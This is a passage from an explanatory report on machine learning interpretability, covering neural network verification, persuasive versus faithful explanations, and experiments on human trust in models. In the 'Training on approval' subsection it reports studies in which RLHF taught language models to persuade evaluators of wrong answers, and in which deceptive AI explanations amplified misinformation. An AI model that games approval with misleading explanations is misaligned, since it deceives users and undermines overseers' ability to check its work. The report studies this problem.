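| Collision advice for aircraft | 300 neurons in each of 45 networks | Ten properties of the advice over ranges of the aircraft's state |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Small changes, to a single pixel or to the whole image, leave the class unchanged |
| Vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Tiny changes to an image leave the class unchanged |
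| Networks that estimate the size of database results | Varies | Larger inputs give larger outputs, and errors stay within limits |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 state variables | Safety conditions hold throughout a bounded range of states |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 tasks in the main part of the competition, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A model's size alone does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify, because checking changes to one pixel of an image is a much smaller problem than checking changes to all of them. The designers of the vision transformers had limited them to a few layers to make verification feasible, and the models classified only about 60% of images correctly.

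Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but many of its outputs may still lack a guarantee. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly. For 66.0%, a verification tool could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would alter the class. Another network, tested against changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. Of 60,000 such verification tasks, 5% were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

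Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Even a correct proof may hold only for exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. This rounding can matter when an output is very close to the limit.

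These methods are difficult to apply to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2, which is small by current standards at 124 million parameters, still chooses the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. The method depends on a safety margin chosen by experiment. Raising the margin from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but reduced the share of cases the method could certify from 54% to 40% at one size of change. The absence of wrong certificates in these tests is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the next certificate will be correct.

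### Writing down what to prove

The main difficulty is stating the desired property precisely, and faster verifiers would not remove it. Engineers can state such properties for the aircraft networks because the five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. They can specify a range of situations and the advice that would be unacceptable in them. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write a formula that covers all photographs of a stop sign and nothing else.

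Researchers therefore settle for proving properties they can state mathematically. The usual one is that small changes to a particular image do not change the class the network assigns to it. If the image shows a stop sign, the proof does not establish that the network classified it correctly or that it will recognise other stop signs. Another approach uses a second network to generate images, for instance of a runway from different positions, and verifies the two networks together. The proof then covers the generated images, which may differ from what a real camera records.

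Text has the same problem. In one task that Ladner and colleagues describe, researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, turned each version into a list of numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier then tried to prove that a small classifier gave every point in the box the same label. The box may contain points that match no sentence, and other rewordings of the original could fall outside it.

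Until recently, the competition's standard language for properties could not describe several runs of the same network at once. It therefore could not express a fairness property such as "changing only the applicant's sex never changes the decision", which compares two runs. A new version, released in 2026, can express such comparisons.

Verification may help people decide which predictions to trust, if they can write a suitable property to check. For example, if a clerk miscounts prior offences by one, the CORELS list's prediction cannot change for a 30-year-old with one prior offence, but it can for a 30-year-old with three. A judge who knows this can have the second record checked again. A verifier could give a similar warning about a network that nobody can read, but the warning would show that a prediction depends on an uncertain input, not that it is wrong.

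### Finding a fault and proving that it has gone

The pneumonia case shows that readability can help people discover which properties to verify. "Asthma never lowers the predicted risk" is easy to write as a formal property, and a verifier could test an opaque network against it. But a verifier checks only the properties people specify, and the researchers thought to ask about asthma only after they had seen it in a readable rule.

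Some guarantees require only that the model be simple. A person can check all 18 cells of the rule list, and one addition gives the worst case of a linear model. Formal methods can provide other guarantees even if the model is unreadable, such as a proof that small changes to an image will not alter the class the model assigns. Finding the smallest explanation of a neural additive model requires both a simple structure and a solver.

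Readability and proof both help in repairing a model. Experts who find a dangerous curve can redraw it, but the new curve may still have a dip that isn't visible in the plot, and a separate term for a pair of inputs may produce part of the same effect. A proof that asthma never lowers the total score, whatever the patient's other inputs, would rule out both problems.

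## Can explanations be made to please people rather than inform them?

A doctor who asks why a model rated a patient as low risk usually cannot check the answer against the model and can only judge whether it sounds right. Developers who want people to use their system can therefore improve its explanations either by describing the model more accurately or by making the description easier to believe.

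Lipton warned in 2016 against uncritically embracing post-hoc explanations, especially those "optimized to placate subjective demands". Developers who optimize for this can produce plausible but misleading explanations without intending to. Lipton points out that people already give such explanations. Universities credit admissions decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, but journalists and social scientists have shown that these words often disguise racial or gender discrimination.

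### Describing and persuading

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations. A descriptive explanation matches the model's outputs as closely as an explanation of its kind can. A persuasive one matches them less closely in order to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or abilities. By this definition, even cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to ten so that people can follow it counts as persuasion. The category is therefore very broad, covering both simplifications that need not favour any conclusion and explanations that favour one by leaving out whatever their readers dislike.

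Herman worries mainly about how researchers test explanations. Users tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that is less faithful to the model can score better with users. Researchers then publish and imitate the highest-scoring methods, so the bias can spread without anyone intending to mislead.

One of Herman's remedies is to make this pull explicit, by adding a penalty for departing from what the user expects. Combined with an ordinary squared error for fidelity, the explanation would minimise

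$$\sum_i\bigl(f(x_i)-e(x_i)\bigr)^2+C\sum_i\bigl(u(x_i)-e(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here *f* is the model's output, *e* is the output that the explanation predicts, and *u* is what the user expects. *C* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far users trust their own judgement over the explanation. If the explanation can take any value for a case, the best value is $(f+Cu)/(1+C)$. Suppose the pneumonia network gives an asthmatic patient a 10% risk of death and the doctor expects 40%. With *C* = 0, the explanation gives 10%. With *C* = 1, it gives 25%, which the doctor will find more reasonable but which makes the fault in the network harder to notice. Herman wants developers to see how much accuracy they are giving up. Developers who tune a method on user ratings may also be giving up accuracy to match users' expectations, without choosing a value for *C*.

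Some researchers consider persuasiveness a merit in an explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) includes "persuasibility" among its measures of quality, and describes how researchers score it by comparing explanations with what human annotators marked as important. If annotators mark the dog in a photograph, a saliency map that outlines the dog scores well even if the network recognised the picture by its background.

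### Explanations built apart from the reasoning

Decades ago, some developers of expert systems thought it was a good idea to separate explanations from reasoning. Early systems such as Mycin explained a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that such lists suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it. They proposed a separate process that would construct the explanation by reorganising the system's reasoning and adding knowledge from elsewhere. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, wrote that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, "a second more understandable approach could be substituted" in such an explanation. Wick thought human experts do much the same, forgetting many of the steps they took and reconstructing a plausible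 account from partial memory and textbook knowledge.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe a tool of this kind for plans to cut metal parts. If a user asked why a plan called for a cutting insert of size 15, the tool would give a rule that recommends a square insert of that size for cuts with a medium chip section, and could cite the textbook the rule came from. The program that made the plan might never have used that rule.

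Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user. They accept the objection for developers, who need to know how the program works. But they argue that most users want to know whether the plan is good, and that an explanation independent of the program's reasoning can reveal faults in the plan. If all the relevant rules favoured a different value from the one in the plan, their tool listed those rules and reported that it could not justify the plan's value.

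This is a good defence of the tool as a second opinion, and warning people when no rule supports an answer could help them decide when to overrule it. But when rules conflicted, the tool favoured the plan. It answered "why?" with a rule supporting the plan, and users had to ask "why not?" about an alternative to see the rules against the plan.

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, took the opposite view, that an explanation deserves trust only if it accurately reflects what the system knows and how it reasons. Yet their system planned explanations partly to persuade. When it advised a programmer to replace one command with another, it looked for a difference between the two that mattered to the programmer's goal of keeping the code easy to maintain, and it drew that difference from the same knowledge it used to give advice. Developers can therefore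 make an explanation persuasive without making it false, as long as they draw its content from the system's reasoning and adapt only the selection and wording to the user.

### The same bail model, accepted and rejected

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, tested what happens when an explanation omits what its readers would object to. They recruited 47 law students, 16 of whom reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 at least some familiarity. The students marked which of 37 inputs a model should use and which it should leave out. The inputs came from records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. The clearest choices to leave out were race and gender, and the clearest to include were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

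The researchers then built a model that the students would dislike. It used race and gender, left out the two inputs that the students most wanted, and correctly classified 83.3% of defendants held back from training. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so the researchers could show it to some students and treat it as a black box for the others. They also produced three rule sets that explained the model with nearly equal fidelity.

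In the main study, 41 students each saw either the model or one explanation and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the two wanted inputs | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the two wanted inputs but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

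The model was the same in every row. Students gave these answers even though the researchers had told them the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

Lakkaraju and Bastani do not give the group sizes, but 41 people in four groups is about ten each, so 9.1% is probably one student out of 11, and 88% is probably eight out of nine. If the model and the explanation were equally convincing, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand experiments. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two students, so the experiment does not establish that adding the wanted inputs had any effect.

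The experiment measured whether people would approve a model, and it counted the model as untrustworthy because students who read it rejected it. It did not test whether anyone would make worse bail decisions. The results also give some support to post-hoc explanation, since the explanation that mentioned race and gender led to almost the same verdict as the model itself. But a reader with only one explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading. The fidelity scores differ by less than two percentage points, so they do not help.

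Even perfect fidelity would not solve this. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove it with an example in which two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in the data. Users want a model to use $x_1$ and ignore $x_2$. The black box outputs 1 whenever $x_2\ge 0$, and the explanation predicts 1 whenever $x_1\ge 0$. The two agree on every case, so fidelity is 100%, but the explanation names the wrong input. They also prove a more general version, in which other inputs, such as postcode, carry enough information to replace a forbidden one, such as race.

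The students could not run the black box. Someone who could run it could expose the difference by testing an invented person with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, for whom the explanation predicts 1 but the black box outputs 0.

In a follow-up, the other six students could explore different explanations interactively, for example by asking how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This is weak evidence, because with six people the true rate of trust could be below 1% or above 60%. It is still plausible that interactive explanations make people harder to mislead, because a developer cannot keep race out of the explanation if the reader asks about it and the tool answers honestly.

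### Explanations that match what experts believe

The law students judged the explanations by what they thought a good model should use. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, studied this habit in 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants imagined recommending image classifiers to an organisation. For each image, they saw a highlighted region and a score between 0 and 1 for how often the explanation's output matched the model's on slightly altered inputs. Han and colleagues call this score faithfulness, although it measures fidelity, since it compares outputs.

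The researchers invented both the maps and the scores so that they could vary them independently. Each map highlighted a region that was either relevant or irrelevant to the correct answer, and each score was either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. Participants learned that every model was 97% accurate. They rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

One task was to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays, which doctors know how to do. When the score was high, doctors rated a model 1.81 points higher on average if the map highlighted the relevant part of the lung. This is reasonable because a reliable map of the wrong region is evidence of a problem with the model. But when the score was very low, a relevant map still raised their ratings by 1.11 points, even though such a map gives almost no information about the model. One doctor wrote that the heat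 maps mattered more than "any F value stats".

Students and doctors behaved the same way after a short lesson on telling two butterfly species apart, so this effect does not require years of training. It may only require knowing what the right answer should look like.

Han and colleagues conclude that experts' trust follows agreement with their own knowledge, while laypeople's trust follows faithfulness. The evidence for experts is much stronger. Agreement had a statistically significant effect in every test of people who knew the task, whereas the score had a significant effect on laypeople in only one test of four. On the X-rays, a high score raised the students' ratings by just 0.32 points with a relevant map and 0.09 with an irrelevant one. (The paper gives its significance threshold as 0.05/36 = 0.0001. The correct value is about 0.0014, which is the one its results follow.)

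The readable asthma rule was valuable because experts could check it against their own knowledge, and the model really did use it to make predictions. When an explanation may be false, the same check can mislead experts, because anyone who knows what they believe can give them an explanation that agrees with their beliefs.

### Reasons without content

An explanation might also persuade people just by being there. Psychologists call an explanation "placebic" if it has the form of a reason but no content, such as "this defendant is high risk because the model gave a high score". Ellen Langer and colleagues found in 1978 that people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and that a meaningless reason worked about as well as a meaningful one. When more was at stake, people paid attention and a meaningful reason worked better.

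Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tried something similar with classifiers that label tweets as offensive, and analysed answers from 286 people. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and each came with no explanation, with the four most influential words highlighted, or with four random words highlighted. The 97% classifier reproduced its own label 98% of the time from the influential words alone, compared with 74% from the random words.

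Random words offered as explanations never raised participants' reported trust, and for the 76% classifier they lowered it from 2.6 to 2.2 on a five-point scale. No kind of explanation made participants trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. However, random words are visibly nonsensical. Papenmeier and colleagues did not test the more dangerous kind of explanation, which looks sensible but misrepresents the model.

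Participants' behaviour was more worrying than their self-reports. They labelled 15 tweets on their own, then labelled the same tweets again while seeing the classifier's labels. The table shows how often they switched to the 97% classifier's label when their first label differed from it.

| Explanation | Switched from a wrong label to the right one | Switched from the right label to a wrong one |
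|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 6% |
| Random words | 19% | 17% |
| Influential words | 32% | 36% |

The faithful explanation helped people correct slightly more of their own mistakes, but it also led many more people to accept the classifier's mistakes. Each condition had only about 32 people, and each person had only about one chance to follow this classifier into an error, so 36% is about 11 people and 6% is about two. Papenmeier and colleagues call the measure ambiguous and highly variable. If the result holds up, an explanation can be true and still mislead people. The highlighted words did produce the wrong label, and seeing them made the label more convincing.

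Explanations can increase trust or reduce it. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), participants working on optimisation tasks trusted a system more after receiving an explanation, whether in rules, pictures or ordinary language. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions from explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations made people trust the system less than no explanation did, possibly because they were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations, which cover why the program chose one action over another, did better than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them. Because the system deserved trust, a developer who judged explanations by preference alone could have missed the better kind.

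### Training on approval

Large language models can write their own explanations, and developers often train them on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the language model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. When people cannot fully check an answer, their judgments depend partly on how convincing it is.

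Training that rewards human approval can favour persuasive explanations over accurate answers. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and people approve 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If the model learns to answer 60% of questions correctly, approval rises to 66%. If it instead learns to explain its wrong answers so persuasively that people approve 60% of them, approval rises to 75%, although the model is no more accurate than before.

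*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports this kind of effect in question answering and programming. Training on an imperfect stand-in for correctness taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, and its unconvincing explanations led many evaluators to say they were unsure.

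The comparison suggests that models learn to persuade because of the reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself. But rewarding correctness alone did not give people what they need to decide which answers to trust either, because someone who is unsure about a correct answer may reject it. Neither reward favoured explanations that are convincing only when the answer is right.

Deliberately false explanations can persuade too. The 2024 experiment *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems and can amplify belief in misinformation* found what its title states. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) uses the word "exoplanations" for text that looks like a model's account of itself but does not describe how the model works. It argues that presenting such text as an explanation is a dark pattern (an interface design that misleads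 users), because people who expect an explanation will take it for one. Approval ratings cannot correct this, since raters see only the text and not the computation behind it.

### Explanations from an interested party

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguish settings where everyone wants an accurate explanation, such as debugging, from those where the provider gains from a different one. A bank that refuses a loan has a reason to prefer an explanation the applicant cannot contest. It can choose the explanation method, its settings and often the comparison data, so it can get a convenient answer without lying. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion would have to forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. When they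 wrote, it was unclear how much explanation the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this in February 2025 in case C-203/22, about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula alone is not enough, but it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The words "actually applied" appear to rule out an explanation that names the wrong inputs, but a company may still be able to choose the most convenient of several true explanations.

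### Choosing a pleasing transparent model

People who build transparent models can also aim to please. Many different models often predict a dataset about equally well (together they form the Rashomon set), so a builder can look for one that its readers will like. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, however, the chosen model also makes the decisions.

In the bail experiment, the explanation that persuaded 88% of the students who read it was a readable set of rules. The rules gave a different prediction from the original model for 1.8% of defendants, so they were at least 81.5% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the original model. A court could have used the rules as its model. The students would then have been right to believe that the model did not use race or gender.

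The pneumonia model shows the same difference. If a developer redraws the asthma curve in the model to satisfy doctors, asthmatic patients get higher risk scores and the hospital admits more of them. The hospital still sends the same patients home if the developer changes only the explanation, and the doctors no longer know there is anything to object to.

A transparent model is also harder to misrepresent. A defendant can work out a prediction from the published rules and compare it with the one the court received. If both used the same data, a single mismatch proves that the court's prediction did not come from those rules. A post-hoc explanation with 98.2% fidelity would disagree with its model for about one defendant in 56, so the provider could dismiss any single mismatch as an approximation error.

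A transparent model that pleases people can still give them false comfort. The rules without race or gender would have treated about 98% of defendants exactly as the rejected model did, so they would do very little for someone who objects to unequal results, even if they satisfied someone who objects to using race as a reason.

A builder can also hide a problem in the inputs. A readable admissions score might award points for leadership, which sounds fair. But the staff who assess leadership might favour applicants of one race. The published formula would be accurate, yet reading it would not reveal the discrimination.

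If developers choose among equally accurate models by asking experts which they prefer, they will tend to build in the experts' mistakes. Accuracy tests can sometimes reveal such a mistake in a transparent model, because a false term changes the model's predictions. A false explanation of a black box doesn't change its predictions, so these tests can never reveal it.

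## Do people who see a transparent model trust it selectively?

If the case for transparency is right, people who can read a model will trust it selectively. Researchers have tested this by measuring three things: how well people can predict the model's output (called simulation), whether they follow the model when it is right, and whether they correct it when it is badly wrong. Selective trust requires both following and correcting, whereas simulation only shows that someone has understood the model.

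The most thorough test is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, recording their hypotheses before collecting data.

### The apartment experiments

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. The small version of the model was

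$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000$$

The large version added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. For each version, some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the resulting price, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

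Participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the price the model would predict ($u_m$), saw the model's prediction ($m$), and gave their own estimate of the price ($u_a$). Simulation error is $|m-u_m|$, and deviation from the model is $|m-u_a|$.

The first ten apartments were ordinary, and the model priced them more accurately than participants did, so following it closely would have helped. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. One was a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment that had sold for $649,000, and the small model priced it at $1.19 million. The other was an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, which the model priced at about $1.5 million. Someone who trusts selectively would deviate little from the model on the ordinary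 apartments and a lot on these two.

The second experiment repeated the first with prices cut to a tenth, which made them close to typical American prices. The third and fourth changed the procedure. The table shows differences in standard deviations, calculated for this report from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

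| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the model (small visible model against the other three) | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | not measured | not measured |
| Following it on ordinary apartments (small visible model against large hidden one) | 0.06 less (n.s.) | 0.06 less (n.s.) | 0.09 more (n.s.) | not tested |
| Correcting its price for the three-bathroom apartment (visible models against hidden ones) | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | 0.01 worse (n.s.) | 0.37 worse without a warning, 0.00 with one |

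People who saw the small model's coefficients were much better at predicting its output, as the researchers expected. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, and in three of the four experiments they were worse at correcting its largest mistake. In the first experiment, their estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price. That difference is small next to $1.5 million, but supporters of transparency would have predicted the opposite effect.

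The result for the real two-bathroom apartment is less clear. In the first experiment, people with visible models and people with hidden models deviated from the model's predicted price by similar amounts. But a separate analysis found that those with visible models were further from the true price. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the true price was so far below the prediction that moving away from the prediction usually meant moving towards the true price.

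Having any model made a bigger difference than seeing how it worked. People with a model had errors about one standard deviation smaller on ordinary apartments than people without one, but those without a model did better on the two-bathroom apartment.

### Why did the coefficients make mistakes harder to correct?

In the third experiment, participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw its price next to their own first estimate and could revise. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the model:

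$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate and $u_2$ the revised one. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1 million and revises to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

In the third experiment, people with visible models corrected the model's mistakes on the unusual apartments about as well as people with hidden ones. Forming an opinion first may have made them look harder at each apartment. But this experiment also had fewer practice apartments than the earlier ones and did not ask people to simulate the model, so the improvement could have come from any of these changes.

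Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the earlier harm. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants could see their guess of the model's prediction while they gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could simulate the model well would have guessed a high prediction for an apartment with three bathrooms, and might then have kept their own estimate close to that guess. The other explanation is information overload, in which the model's coefficients distract participants from the apartment itself.

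The fourth experiment removed the simulation step. People with the visible model still did worse, so anchoring on a simulated price cannot be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With this warning, the groups with the visible and hidden models did equally well on the three-bathroom apartment. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the gap between the groups was 0.35 standard deviations without the warning and 0.16 with it, but that difference could be due to chance.

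These results fit the overload explanation, although two coefficients and a constant are not much information to process. The researchers did not measure attention, and people may have concentrated on the model's arithmetic instead of asking whether its answer made sense. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), a news article, attributes the result to "a false sense of trust". That explanation fits less well, because in the first two experiments seeing the coefficients did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments.

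In a pilot study for the third experiment, people who had seen the small model's coefficients on earlier apartments gave first estimates for the next apartment that were closer to the model's price, even though they had not yet seen that price. They had apparently learned to value apartments as the model did. This could help people whose own estimates would be less accurate than the model's, but it could also make people's judgement a less independent check on the model's mistakes.

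The comparison between the small visible model and the large hidden one also changes both visibility and the number of inputs. The full statistical results separate the two, and the signs of the published tests show the direction of each effect. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients deviated slightly more from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments, by about 0.15 standard deviations. In the third, they gave the model's advice more weight, by about 0.23 standard deviations, without becoming worse at correcting its predictions for the unusual apartments. This is the closest any of the four experiments comes to showing selective trust, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the effect in the first experiment went in the opposite direction.

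### Choosing whether to use a model

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested a more flexible kind of transparent model. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm's predictions even when those predictions are better than their own. The study asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model was additive, like the one for pneumonia, with six inputs and a typical error of about 80 bicycles. About half the participants saw the model's curves.

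In two of the three versions of the task, participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model for all 20 predictions. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that chance could easily produce. Letting people adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

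An all-or-nothing choice cannot show whether people trust a model selectively. The third version of the task is a better test, because participants saw every prediction and could change it as much as they liked. Their average error was 96.6 bicycles with the curves and 102.7 without, but only 100 people took part in this version, so the difference may be due to chance. Both groups would have done better by accepting every prediction unchanged.

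Participants with the curves also had slightly lower errors in the other two versions. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 people to reliably detect an effect this small. Their results therefore rule out a large benefit from transparency but not a modest one. Participants also saw the curves when the researchers introduced the model, before they knew they would have to choose, and some may have paid little attention.

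### Transparent models against explained black boxes

The apartment and bicycle experiments did not include post-hoc explanations, so they cannot show whether a transparent model is better than a black box with one. Few experiments compare the two directly. Three of these measure how well people understand or choose models, but none of the three measures whether people rely on the right predictions.

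John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group saw a transparent points system, two saw explanations of a small neural network (Shapley values for one group, counterfactuals for the other), and the fourth saw no explanation. The two models were about equally accurate. Participants then answered two questions of each kind, and the table shows the average number they got right.

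| Questions | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this input help or hurt your application? | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| How should you change your request to improve your chances? | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| What would happen if your circumstances were different? | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values were best for explaining the decision the algorithm had already made, but they hardly helped people work out what would change it, as one would expect from the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues. Yet participants who saw Shapley values rated their ability to improve their chances higher (4.46 out of 7) than those who saw no explanation (3.97).

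The points system did well partly because people could look up the answers, some of which were surprising. For example, asking for €3,500 instead of €1,500 improved the applicant's chances. However, the participants only imagined themselves as applicants, and none had to decide whether the algorithm was right.

The other two comparisons are less favourable to transparent models. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) recruited 336 people who worked in education or property. Each saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear model, and one black box, with or without SHAP values. For each model, participants predicted the output for one case and named the most important input to the whole model. On average, they did about equally well with readable models and black boxes, and they found the readable ones more confusing. But every participant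 also saw a summary of how important each input was, so nobody had a completely unexplained black box. Some also misunderstood the second question and named the most important input for the individual case.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to pick which of two models would predict Airbnb prices in New York more accurately. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles. Some participants saw the weights of a linear model (ridge or lasso). Others saw SHAP values for a black box, or random numbers as a control.

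| What participants saw | Correct with 19 inputs | Correct with 8 more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% |

The linear models did slightly better with 19 inputs, but SHAP did clearly better with the larger set. Participants shown random numbers probably reached 60.2% because they could also see each model's error on the example they were shown, and choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right six times out of ten. Transparency also had little chance to help in this experiment, because the linear models' weights appeared as bar charts that looked just like SHAP charts, and participants never had to follow a calculation from the inputs to a price.

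These three experiments suggest that the better choice between a transparent model and an explained black box depends on the question people have to answer. They do not show that either is better overall for selective trust.

### What happens when explanations accompany predictions

Many more experiments have tested post-hoc explanations alone. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) observes that these studies have generally not confirmed that explanations improve appropriate reliance.

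Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people to guess a person's age from a photograph. People working alone were off by 10.0 years on average, and people shown a network's prediction were off by 8.4. The error was 8.0 years when the prediction came with a saliency map from the same network, 8.5 with a map from a network trained to rely on the background, and 8.7 with a random map. None of the maps made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or to how closely people followed the prediction. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being understandable and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones. Giving the network a name, Pat, and a picture also produced an error of 8.0 years.

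Explanations can also make over-reliance worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, even though examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. Other studies report positive results, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024).

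*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result.

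How well people worked with an AI depended on whether they were already good at the task. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same procedure with fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, knowledge of birds may do more than knowledge of the model to help people trust the AI selectively.

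An update two years later was more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when it gave explanations. This does not show that people trusted it selectively, because following a more accurate AI more often improves performance even if they follow it blindly. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The comparison between AI with and without explanations was exploratory, and papers that used explanations may have differed in other ways. The analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, the systems most likely to be transparent.

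### When an explanation makes checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation helps a decision-maker only if it makes the answer easier to check. Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws a path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. This check works regardless of how the AI found the path or whether the drawing reflects its reasoning.

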